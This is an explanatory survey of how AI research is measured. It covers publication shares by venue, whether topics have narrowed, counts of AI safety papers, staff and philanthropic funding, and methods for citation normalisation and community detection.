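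Researchers can also move to other conferences. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), active language researchers published about 80% of their papers at language conferences from 2015 to 2020, but only 63% by 2025. The share they published at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31% between 2015 and 2025. If these researchers wrote 100 papers in 2020 and 200 in 2025, their output would have doubled, but a count of their papers at language conferences would rise by only 58%, from 80 to 126. Their additional papers at machine learning conferences would be counted as growth in machine learning.

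### Has AI research narrowed?

Some researchers worry that deep learning has crowded out other approaches to AI, which would leave the field with few alternatives if deep learning ran into serious limits. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) is the best-known early test of this concern. It used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to find 750 topics in AI papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020. It then removed 193 topics that were either very common or hard to interpret, and measured diversity in three ways.

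The first is balance, meaning how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares:

concentration = (share of topic 1)² + (share of topic 2)² + …

On the first measure, concentration, ten topics with equal shares of papers score 0.10. If one topic takes half of all papers and the other nine split the rest equally, the score rises to 0.28. The second measure, Weitzman diversity, uses only how different the topics are from one another, so it would not change in this example as long as all ten topics still had papers. The third, the Rao-Stirling index, uses both the topics' shares and their differences. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results.

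Klinger and colleagues concluded that diversity had stagnated in recent years, which is a weaker finding than that it had narrowed. They also found that research involving companies was less diverse than academic research and more focused on deep learning. Their method may understate concentration because they removed topics that appeared in more than 10% of papers. Most of these were stock academic phrases, but the rule would also remove the vocabulary of any method that became common enough. Data for the early years are also sparse, since 94% of the AI papers date from after 2012.

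Later evidence points more clearly to narrowing. Zhou and colleagues sorted their conference and journal papers into 150 topics and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are the same size and approaches 1 when one topic has all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose, as deep learning took off. This result adds useful support because it comes from a different set of papers and a different topic model, but the data end in 2021, before the boom in language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) shows that language models went from almost nothing to the largest topic at leading conferences within three years.

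*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures how much vocabulary differs between papers. It describes computer science as coalescing around areas such as deep learning and generative AI, while diversity in physics and mathematics stayed almost flat. These results call for some caution. Diversity in health and life sciences also seemed to fall steeply, but much of the fall disappeared after the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases, because the papers had converged more in format than in subject.

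In the AI Index counts, by contrast, research became slightly more evenly spread across the ten topics between 2023 and 2024, with the concentration formula giving 0.231 for the first year and 0.218 for the second. Generative AI and language processing were small enough in 2023 for their growth to even out the distribution. If they keep growing, they will eventually raise concentration instead. The result also depends on how the topics are defined. Most work on generative AI uses deep learning, so a classification by method might have shown narrowing over the same year.

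AI research has meanwhile spread to more applications. ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* searched all of science for very large, unusually fast-growing groups of papers linked by citations. Of the 39 it found, 21 were related to AI, and their subjects included plant diseases, lithium-ion batteries and AI lessons in schools. The evidence is consistent with researchers converging on fewer methods while applying them to more problems.

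A method's share of AI publications can fall even when the number of papers on it does not. The number of AI articles in ETO's data grew 2.2-fold between 2017 and 2022, so a topic that lost half its share would still have had about 10% more papers in 2022. In the AI Index, publications on evolutionary computation, an older approach that improves solutions by imitating natural selection, stayed at about 17,000 a year in 2023 and 2024, while those on generative AI surged.

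## AI safety counted in papers, people and money

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through ordinary errors or a loss of human control over very capable systems. Analysts have measured it in papers, staff and grants, and these measures give different estimates of both its size and its growth. Its papers are hard to count partly because arXiv has no category for AI safety, so a classifier cannot learn the field's boundary from authors' own labels, as it can for robotics or computer vision.

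### A broad count of safety articles

ETO counts research as AI safety if it helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. The definition covers robustness to unusual or malicious inputs, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human intentions, monitoring, and testing of systems in use. It excludes most privacy research, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, research agendas, and studies of how AI might destabilise governments. For example, a paper on reducing gender bias in a hiring tool would count, but one that lists open problems in controlling superhuman AI probably would not.

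To apply the definition, staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the original label only 75% of the time. To get more training data without reading more articles, the team used 83 rules for predicting whether an article is relevant. Most are based on keywords, venues or publication years, and 14 use groups of articles with similar wording. Every rule had at least 74% precision on a small labelled set. Software combined the predictions into "weak" labels for thousands of articles, and the team trained the final classifier on those labels.

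The classifier had 73% precision and 80% recall on hand-labelled articles. At those rates, its total would be about 9% too high. But ETO's scores imply that about 31% of the hand-labelled articles were about safety, a far higher share than in AI research as a whole, so the size of the error in the full collection is unknown.

ETO has released three sets of results. The first appeared in *The state of global AI safety research* and the second in *Still a drop in the bucket*. The totals for 2019 to 2024 are estimates from ETO's country tables.

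| Years | Safety articles | Growth over the period | Share of AI articles | Share with a US author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 312% | 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 (implied) | – | 3% (implied) | 21% |

Growth of 312% over five years is about 33% a year. Between 2017 and 2022, safety articles grew 4.2-fold and all AI articles 2.2-fold, so safety's share nearly doubled. Much of the apparent rise from 2% to 3% between editions could be rounding, because the totals for 2017 to 2022 (30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million) give 2.5%.

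The fall in the US share is also misleading. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is 13,500 articles with a US author in 2018–2023, but the newer tables list only 11,829 for 2019–2024. The count should have risen, because US output was growing and the newer window replaced 2018 with 2024. It fell because the data changed between the two editions. The Emerging Technology Observatory reworked its records of authors' affiliations and warned that some counts would drop. It also lost one of its databases, but the 7% of publications lost with it are too few to explain the whole difference.

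Comparisons within one edition of the data are safer. In the newest data, safety makes up 4.5% of AI articles with a US author, 1.5% of those with a Chinese author and 1.2% of those with an Indian author. Semafor reported 5% for the United States and 1% for China in 2017–2021, so the gap between the two countries is not new. Safety research grew faster than AI research overall in all nine countries for which ETO lists both growth rates. In China, safety research grew by 365% and AI research overall by 119%.

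### A narrower count at three conferences

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, uses narrower definitions of both safety and AI. It covers all 55,794 main-conference papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest general machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety (misalignment and risks from advanced systems); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Much of what ETO counts as safety falls into the second and third classes.

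The model labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019 (0.3%) and 999 of 11,979 in 2026 (8.3%). The sharpest jump came between 2023 and 2024, from 101 papers to 370. The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which takes place late in the year. The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so the 8.3% may change little, but the count will rise, by about 83 for every thousand NeurIPS papers if the share is the same.

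The narrower definition gives the larger share mostly because the two figures cover different years. Over 2019 to 2024, the period of ETO's latest data, the conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, compared with ETO's 3%. The conference share passed ETO's average only in 2024.

The post does not give precision or recall, but the low shares in early years limit the false-positive rate for those years. Even if all nine safety papers from 2019 were mistakes, the model would have wrongly flagged only 0.3% of papers that year. The rate could be higher now, because more ordinary language-model papers use words such as "alignment" and "safety".

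The model also gave each of the 2,328 safety papers one topic.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 657 |
| Alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to check) | 164 |
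| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrusted model can do) | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study) | 5 |
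| Biological risk | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

The researchers then searched the full texts for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a tie in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share from 16% to about 17%. Rankings of individual organisations depend much more on the counting rule. Google DeepMind, for example, led 42 papers but had at least one author on 107.

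### What companies publish

The conference data reveal little about how an AI company divides its research. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (January 2026) examined what three companies publish on their own websites. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate, from the titles alone, the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else, and fitted a trend to each company's share of safety items. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, so the data do not support a firm ranking.

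Finke doubted that the share is a good measure of effort. The analysis counts a blog post the same as a paper, and a small project the same as a large one. OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does. Anthropic's share may have fallen simply because its product teams have started to publish more.

Readers on LessWrong found further problems. One was that Finke had missed a separate Anthropic blog for alignment research. Another reader pointed out that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share, and that all three companies keep most research on improving their own language models private. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 others, and publishes 10 of the safety projects and 8 of the others. Safety would be 20% of its projects but 56% of its publications. A company's safety share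 could therefore change because it changed what it publishes, even if its priorities stayed the same.

Finke suggested using preprints instead of blog posts. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a larger scale in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, combining papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites with OpenAlex records to get 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. This makes the comparison between companies and universities fairer, though it still misses unreleased research.

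### Counting the people

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best-known headcount, estimates that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025. It estimates that non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500 FTEs over the same period. McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Where only part of an organisation worked on safety, McAleese guessed the fraction. The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs, including 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

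The doubling comes from comparing two lists made three years apart, so some of it may reflect a more thorough search. The 2025 list alone gives slower growth. It gives one staff figure and a starting year for each organisation. If every organisation had always been its present size, those that existed in 2022 would have had 386 FTEs that year, and the increase to 604 would be 56%. But organisations such as Anthropic have grown a lot since 2022, so this calculation probably understates growth.

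Commenters on the post objected that the count covers only people at organisations known for AI safety and so misses others who work on it. McAleese agreed. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, wrote that the center had about 18 technical FTEs rather than the 10 listed, and that the list omitted many Chinese groups and academics who do not describe themselves as safety researchers. Another commenter thought dozens of organisations were missing. But some figures were too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence estimated that perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed for it did work relevant to risks from advanced AI.

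The headcount also divides safety research differently from the conference papers. Three model-evaluation organisations (the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research) have 100 FTEs between them, or 17% of the technical total, while dangerous-capability evaluations make up 2% of the conference papers. McAleese gave each organisation a single category, which exaggerates the contrast, but much evaluation work never becomes a conference paper. The AI Security Institute, for example, tests leading models before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Such testing is research effort, but it may produce only a private report to the company. The two sources are closer for interpretability, which has about 20% of the staff and 28% of the papers.

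### Philanthropic and government money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

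Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists the main philanthropic funders. Manifund is itself a small grant-maker in the field.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
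| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m |
| **Sum** | **$566m** | **$1.85bn** |

The sum for 2026 probably overstates safety funding. It counts some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, although Manifund expects the effect to be small. Several figures are planned amounts. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target, and the OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of grants from its AI resilience programme, which also covers biological threats and cybersecurity. Macroscopic's figure covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare. It is safer to say that philanthropic commitments should exceed $1 billion in 2026, mostly from one funder.

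Even for a single funder, the total depends on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving puts its own 2025 figure at $351 million. Its public database shows $324 million from its main AI fund, and Manifund reached $409 million by adding a broader fund for global catastrophic risks.

A commitment can also cover several years, so it is different from a year's spending. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Coefficient Giving has encouraged organisations to budget more for computing power and salaries, so funding can triple without tripling the number of researchers. Some support is not cash. Manifund's table leaves out Nvidia's five-year commitment to provide computing power worth $250 million for safety and security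 research in the UK.

No comparable total exists for governments. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. This was part of a package of about £600 million, but the largest share goes to biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Counting the whole package as AI safety research would overstate the UK's contribution several times over. The institute's grants to outside researchers total just over £15 million. In the United States, two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly offer universities about $1.5 million per project for a year's work on interpretability, control and robustness.

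Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, also helps pay for measuring it. Semafor reported that it had given over $100 million to CSET, which runs ETO. The conference study had a grant from BlueDot. A fully independent check would be useful, though these funding ties are no reason to reject the counts.

### Why papers grew faster than staff

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
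| Safety papers at three conferences | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 |
| Share of accepted papers | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Technical safety FTEs | 300 | – | – | 600 |
| Non-technical safety FTEs | 100 | – | – | 500 |
| Coefficient Giving commitments | – | – | $168m | $351m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund grants | – | $33m | $41m | $35m |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of conference papers on safety rose 15.5-fold, while technical staff doubled. The conferences themselves grew 2.5-fold, which accounts for about a third of the rise on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from a 6.3-fold increase in safety's share of the papers. ETO's broader count of safety papers has grown at a rate closer to that of staff. At its average rate for 2018 to 2023, it would grow 2.3-fold in three years.

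Most of the additional conference papers came from outside the established safety organisations. Excluding 45 papers whose text the researchers could not retrieve, the number of safety papers rose by 906, from 48 in 2022 to 954 in 2026. Of the 2026 papers, 804 had no known tie to a safety organisation or funder. Even if none of the 2022 papers had a known tie either, papers without one would account for 83% of the increase. Established groups published the other 150 papers in 2026, at least three times as many as in 2022, even without NeurIPS.

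The boom in language-model research gave outsiders a reason to work on AI safety. Anyone who studies these models may come across jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or want to know how the models work inside.

But some of these researchers may be doing much the same work as before under a new label. It is especially easy to relabel work on explainable AI as interpretability, research on resisting malicious inputs as safety, and fine-tuning as alignment training. Strauss and colleagues, for instance, count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as alignment, though companies also use both to make their products more helpful.

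Relabelling in those three topics cannot explain the whole increase. The other 14 topics have 916 papers between 2019 and 2026. At most 114 of these date from 2019 to 2022, because there were only 114 safety papers in total in those years. At least 802 therefore date from 2023 to 2026, a seven-fold rise while the number of accepted papers rose 2.5-fold. One could measure the relabelling by checking whether the people who wrote safety papers in 2025 were already working on the same problems in 2022.

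Changes in definition do not explain the conference trend either, because the researchers used the same model and classes for every year. Such changes affect the other measures more, as the fall in ETO's US count shows. If McAleese searched more thoroughly in 2025, the resulting staff count exaggerates growth, and correcting it would widen the gap between staff and papers.

The effect of the incomplete list of organisations is harder to separate from the arrival of outsiders, because an academic who takes up safety full-time is both an outsider and an FTE missing from the count. The omissions are large. McAleese's technical list does not name Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences or IBM, which have 588, 494 and 241 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 in ETO's data. ETO's definition is broad, so many of those articles would not meet McAleese's standard. Omissions affect measured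 growth only if they become more common, and the falling share of papers with ties to known organisations suggests that they do.

A rough estimate of the missing effort assumes that each of the 804 papers without a known tie had five authors, which is typical of recent AI papers. The work took about 400 FTEs if each author spent a tenth of a year on the paper, and about 1,300 if each spent a third of a year. The true figure depends on how researchers divide their time, which nobody has measured, but outsiders could easily be contributing as much effort as the 600 people in McAleese's count.

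### Which figure to use

The conference share is the best measure of how much attention mainstream machine learning researchers give to risks from advanced AI, but it misses most work on evaluations, control and policy, which is published elsewhere. ETO's figures are useful for broader questions about reliability, bias and safety across all of AI, and for comparing countries within one edition.

McAleese's headcount is more useful than any count of papers for questions about dedicated organisations, such as how many new researchers they could train or how much money they could absorb. Grant commitments help show where those organisations are heading. Neither measure includes a professor who spends one day a week on safety, funded by a general university grant.

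Forecasters need figures for a particular safety problem to predict how quickly research on it will advance, and the topic counts are a start. A rise in interpretability papers doesn't measure progress on AI control, which has 11 FTEs in McAleese's list and nine conference papers in eight years.

None of these sources can show what share of AI companies' research goes to safety, which was Finke's original question. Measuring that share would require the companies to release staff numbers and computing budgets for safety and for everything else, using a common definition.

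## Citation counts and maps of research communities

Paper counts give the same weight to a paper that nobody reads and one that thousands of researchers build on. They also depend on categories that someone has to define in advance. Citations can help with both. The number of citations to a paper shows how much other researchers have noticed it, and the pattern of citations lets an analyst group papers on the same problem without first defining that problem.

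### What a citation indicates

Researchers cite for many reasons. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) reviewed 41 studies of those reasons. One school of thought holds that researchers cite mainly to credit work that influenced them, and another that they cite to persuade readers and defend their own claims. The studies found both motives, and they found that only a small percentage of citations point to work that had an important influence on the citing paper.

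Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used a language model to classify about 64,000 passages with citations from 1,746 papers at three language processing conferences in 2025. The model labelled 21% of the citations as supporting the cited work, 19% as contrasting with it and 60% as merely mentioning it. These percentages are approximate, because the labels agreed only moderately with those of three human readers. A contrasting citation isn't always a criticism, because the category includes baselines, the existing methods that a new method has to beat. If anything, being cited as a baseline is better evidence that a method matters than a passing mention in an introduction.

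Works that authors merely mentioned averaged about 670 citations, compared with 322 for works they contrasted with their own. Many of the most-cited works are therefore background reading, such as papers that introduce a large benchmark. Papers that describe software can also be highly cited, since anyone who uses PyTorch may cite the paper that describes it, whatever they use it for.

Citation counts don't measure how many hours the cited work took. A short paper with a useful technique can attract thousands of citations, while a three-year robotics project can attract ten.

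Growth in a sub-field's output also raises the number of citations per paper. Suppose every paper in a sub-field cites 20 papers published in the same sub-field two years earlier. If the sub-field publishes the same number of papers every year, each one receives 20 citations on average. If output doubles every two years, each one receives 40, even if the papers are no better than before.

### Delay and normalisation

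*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that papers at top AI conferences cite two-year-old work more than work of any other age, and that the work they cite is about five years old on average. A paper from 2025 has therefore received only a small part of its eventual citations by the end of 2026.

Fields also differ in how many references authors include and how recent those references are. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, describe the usual correction:

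normalised citation score = citations to the paper ÷ average citations to papers from the same field and year

Suppose a computer vision paper from 2021 has 60 citations and a robotics paper from 2023 has 12. If the averages for their fields and years are 40 and 6, dividing each paper's citations by its average gives the vision paper a score of 1.5 and the robotics paper a score of 2.0. The robotics paper is therefore cited more relative to other papers of its field and age.

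This correction makes individual papers comparable across sub-fields, but it removes any difference in average citations between the sub-fields themselves. The average robotics paper and the average vision paper both score exactly 1, so adding up the scores in a sub-field just gives its number of papers. To compare attention per paper in robotics and vision, an analyst needs a wider reference group, such as all of computer science, but the scores then reflect the two sub-fields' different citation habits again.

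No single breadth of field is correct for comparing citation counts. A language-model paper from 2023 might look outstanding compared with the rest of computer science but ordinary compared with other papers on language models. Waltman and van Eck point out that an analyst could correct for differences between disciplines, then specialties, then topics within a specialty, until the indicator contained no information. They call the choice of level "a normative decision". Web of Science has about 250 categories, while one university ranking uses about 4,000 fields.

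### Papers funded by technology companies

Muehlhauser and Sinick wanted to weight researcher-years by quality, and citations are the obvious weights to try. Gnewuch and Ruas sorted 49,811 papers from ten top AI conferences by acknowledged funder, which gives a way to see what such weights would do.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
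| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from a five-year period have at least 570 citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages match the h5-index divided by the number of papers. This comparison is unfair because it favours small groups. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with public or non-profit funding needed 893. The medians are better evidence, and they are still about twice as high for company-funded papers.

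The type of funding explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between the two and wrote that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the figure should be under 2%. The comparison also doesn't show that company money makes research more influential. Companies may fund researchers who were already prominent, and some of their most-cited papers describe free tools.

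*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) used authors' affiliations and concluded, more cautiously, that it is too simple to say the largest technology companies dominate AI research. Papers from these companies made up 38% of all company papers but received 57% of the citations to company papers. However, the most-cited papers were collaborations between these companies and universities, and the ideas that spread most through citations came about equally from companies, universities and collaborations.

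Two other findings by Gnewuch and Ruas are weaker than the full title of their paper suggests. The title refers to "greater insularity", but company-funded papers cited one another only two percentage points more than the average for the three groups, and each of the other groups favoured its own papers more strongly. Company-funded papers also had only a slight preference for recent work, citing work that was 4.79 years old on average, about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cited.

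The difference in citation counts matters more for measuring effort. Company-funded papers make up 10% of the total, but at the average citation counts in the table they would have 22% of the citations. Weighting by citations would therefore more than double the companies' apparent share of effort, even if their papers took no more work than anyone else's. The 22% is only a rough estimate, because the averages imply 6.7 million citations, while the study gives a total of 2.3 million. Weighting should affect comparisons between sub-fields less, at least for the largest ones, because companies funded similar shares of the papers in language processing (11%) and machine learning (10%).

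### Three ways to link papers

Citations are more useful for finding out which papers belong together. The usual methods are direct citation, co-citation and bibliographic coupling, and they can give different answers for the same papers. Take six papers:

| Paper | Year | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2015 | none of the others |
| Q | 2015 | none of the others |
| R | 2016 | none of the others |
| A | 2022 | P, Q |
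| B | 2022 | P, Q |
| C | 2023 | A, Q, R |

- **Direct citation** links each paper to the papers it cites. A and B each have links to P and Q, and C has links to A, Q and R. There is no link between A and B.
- **Co-citation** links two papers if a later paper cites both. P and Q have a link of strength 2, because A and B both cite the pair. C's references add links of strength 1 between A and Q, A and R, and Q and R. B and C have no links, because no paper in the set cites them yet.
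- **Bibliographic coupling** links two papers if they cite the same earlier work. A and B have a link of strength 2, because they share P and Q. C has a link of strength 1 with each of them, through Q.

Only bibliographic coupling identifies A and B as closely related. It also works as soon as a paper appears, whereas co-citation works only after other people have cited the paper. But coupling cannot link P, Q and R, which share no references. It can also link unrelated papers simply because they both cite PyTorch.

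### From links to communities

Once papers have links, a program can divide them into research clusters, also known as communities, with many links inside each one and few between them. A widely used program is the Leiden algorithm, from Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*. It looks for the division with the highest score on a formula that the analyst chooses. A common choice is modularity, which adds up the following quantity over all communities:

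(links inside the community ÷ all links) − γ × (link ends in the community ÷ all link ends)²

Each link has one end at each of the two papers it joins, so a paper with five links has five link ends. The resolution setting, γ (gamma), favours smaller communities when it is higher. When γ is 1, the squared term is the share of links expected inside the community if links were random but each paper kept the same number of them. A community therefore adds to the score if it has more internal links than chance would produce.

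The analyst's choice of γ can change the number of communities even when the links stay the same. Suppose six papers form two triangles joined by one link. There are seven links in total, and each triangle has three internal links and half of the link ends. At γ = 1, treating the triangles as two communities scores 2 × (3/7 − 0.25) = 0.36, and treating all six papers as one community scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the program would keep the triangles apart. If γ is below about 0.29, a single community scores higher than two. If γ is above about 2.3, breaking up the triangles scores higher than keeping them whole.

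The Leiden algorithm cannot try every possible division, because even a small network has too many. Instead it improves the division step by step:

1. Each paper starts in its own community. The program moves papers one at a time into whichever community raises the score most, and returns to a paper only if its neighbours have moved.
2. The program then re-examines each community from the inside. It splits the community back into single papers and merges them again, but only where the links are strong enough. Some communities come out in several pieces.
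3. Each piece becomes a single point in a smaller network, and the process starts again with these points in place of papers. It ends when no move raises the score.

The second step is the main improvement over the older Louvain algorithm. The Louvain algorithm can move a paper to another community even when it is the only paper connecting two halves of its current one. The two halves can then remain a single community with no link between them. In tests by Traag and colleagues, up to 16% of the communities the Louvain algorithm found were disconnected in this way, and up to 25% were badly connected.

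Maximising modularity can merge separate communities, and no algorithm can fix this. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy imagined a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five members, all linked to one another, and a single link joins it to the next group. The natural division into 30 communities scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores 0.888, so a program that maximises modularity gives the wrong answer. The problem gets worse as the network grows. By their formula, in a network with a billion links, maximising modularity at γ = 1 can merge two communities that each have up to about 22,000 internal links, even if only one link joins them. A small sub-field such as AI control could be merged into a larger neighbour.

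Analysts can avoid this limit by using a different formula, the Constant Potts Model, which subtracts γ times the number of possible pairs of papers in each community. γ acts as a minimum density, and *Significant Scales in Community Structure* (2013) describes it as the desired density of the communities. At γ = 0.1, for example, a community of 25 papers has 300 possible pairs and needs at least 30 links. The analyst still has to choose γ, so the number of communities on a map of science depends partly on that choice.

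### Clusters of AI safety research

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used CSET's map of citation clusters to look for three kinds of safety research. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained keywords such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning" and at least half of the papers were about AI. They cut the list to 13 by reading titles. They then read a random sample of abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped clusters in which fewer than 40% of papers were relevant, which left eight.

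| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant share, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning (systems that learn from people what their goal should be) | 3 | 4,039 | 56–81% |

Unlike a keyword search, a cluster can capture papers that use different words for the same problem, but it also captures related papers that may be off topic. Many of the reward-learning papers were about robots that copy human demonstrations, and Toner and Acharya found that much of this work fit awkwardly within AI safety. They also estimate the relevant share of one of these clusters as 81% in the main text but 56% in an appendix. Depending on which figures are right, about 12,400 to 12,700 of the 15,197 papers in the eight clusters are relevant.

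Toner and Acharya compared the 15,197 papers with 1.9 million in all clusters mostly about AI, and concluded that safety may be less than 1% of AI research. This is probably too low for the subject as a whole, because safety papers can also be in large clusters about something else, such as ordinary reinforcement learning. The five clusters they rejected at the last step contain only about 530 relevant papers. ETO's broader, article-by-article count put the share at 2% for 2017 to 2022.

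One cluster that failed the test for AI content was about the risks and future of AI. Its most-cited work was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*, which had far more citations than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that set out technical research problems. Citation counts in that cluster were a better indicator of how well known a work was than of research activity.

CSET updated its map in August 2021, before Toner and Acharya published, and the update changed all eight of their clusters. They could match each one to a similar cluster on the new map, but the new boundaries would complicate any measure of growth.

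### A hundred thousand communities

In *Keeping Pace with the Frontier*, Murdick and Klavans (2026) treat such changes as information about where research is going. They used bibliographic coupling and the Leiden algorithm to build maps from OpenAlex papers for 2014–2018, 2017–2021 and 2020–2024. Each map has roughly 100,000 communities of at least 25 papers. Earlier maps in the same line of work used direct citation. Switching to coupling raised the number of communities in the 2018 map by 14% but slightly reduced predictive accuracy.

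One community in the 2018 map worked on editing images with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. By 2021 it had split into four communities, which worked on filling in missing parts of videos, biometric security, video compression, and editing images through a model's internal representation of them. Suppose the original community published 400 papers and each of its four successors published 150. An analyst who followed only one successor would see a fall from 400 to 150, although the total had risen to 600. A count under the fixed label "computer vision" would include the growth but would not show the change in research topics.

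The same process happened on a larger scale with language models. Murdick and Klavans found nine communities with 12,273 papers devoted to them in the 2018 map, and 92 communities with 30,220 papers in the 2024 map. One of the new communities tests language models on medical licensing exams. ETO counts more than four times as many articles on language models for nearly the same years. The most likely reason is that Murdick and Klavans selected whole communities by their most characteristic phrases, which leaves out papers that use language models in communities focused on other subjects.

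Analysts have used citation clusters to compare funders' grants and to forecast which topics will grow. Murdick and Klavans instead predict how many citations per paper each community will receive after the period that the map covers. They started with nine quantities, including the number of papers, the number of authors, how many authors leave, and citations to and from other communities. They measured each in four ways, such as its latest value and its growth rate. A statistical procedure then selected 28 of the resulting 36 features.

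The model accounted for 67% of the variation between communities in the 2018 map (an R² of 0.67) and 73% in the 2021 map. Murdick and Klavans measured this fit on the same data they used to estimate the equations, so these figures probably overstate how well the model would forecast. As a check, they applied the 2021 equations to the 2018 communities and got an R² of 0.60, which means the typical error was still more than 60% as large as the typical difference between a community and the average.

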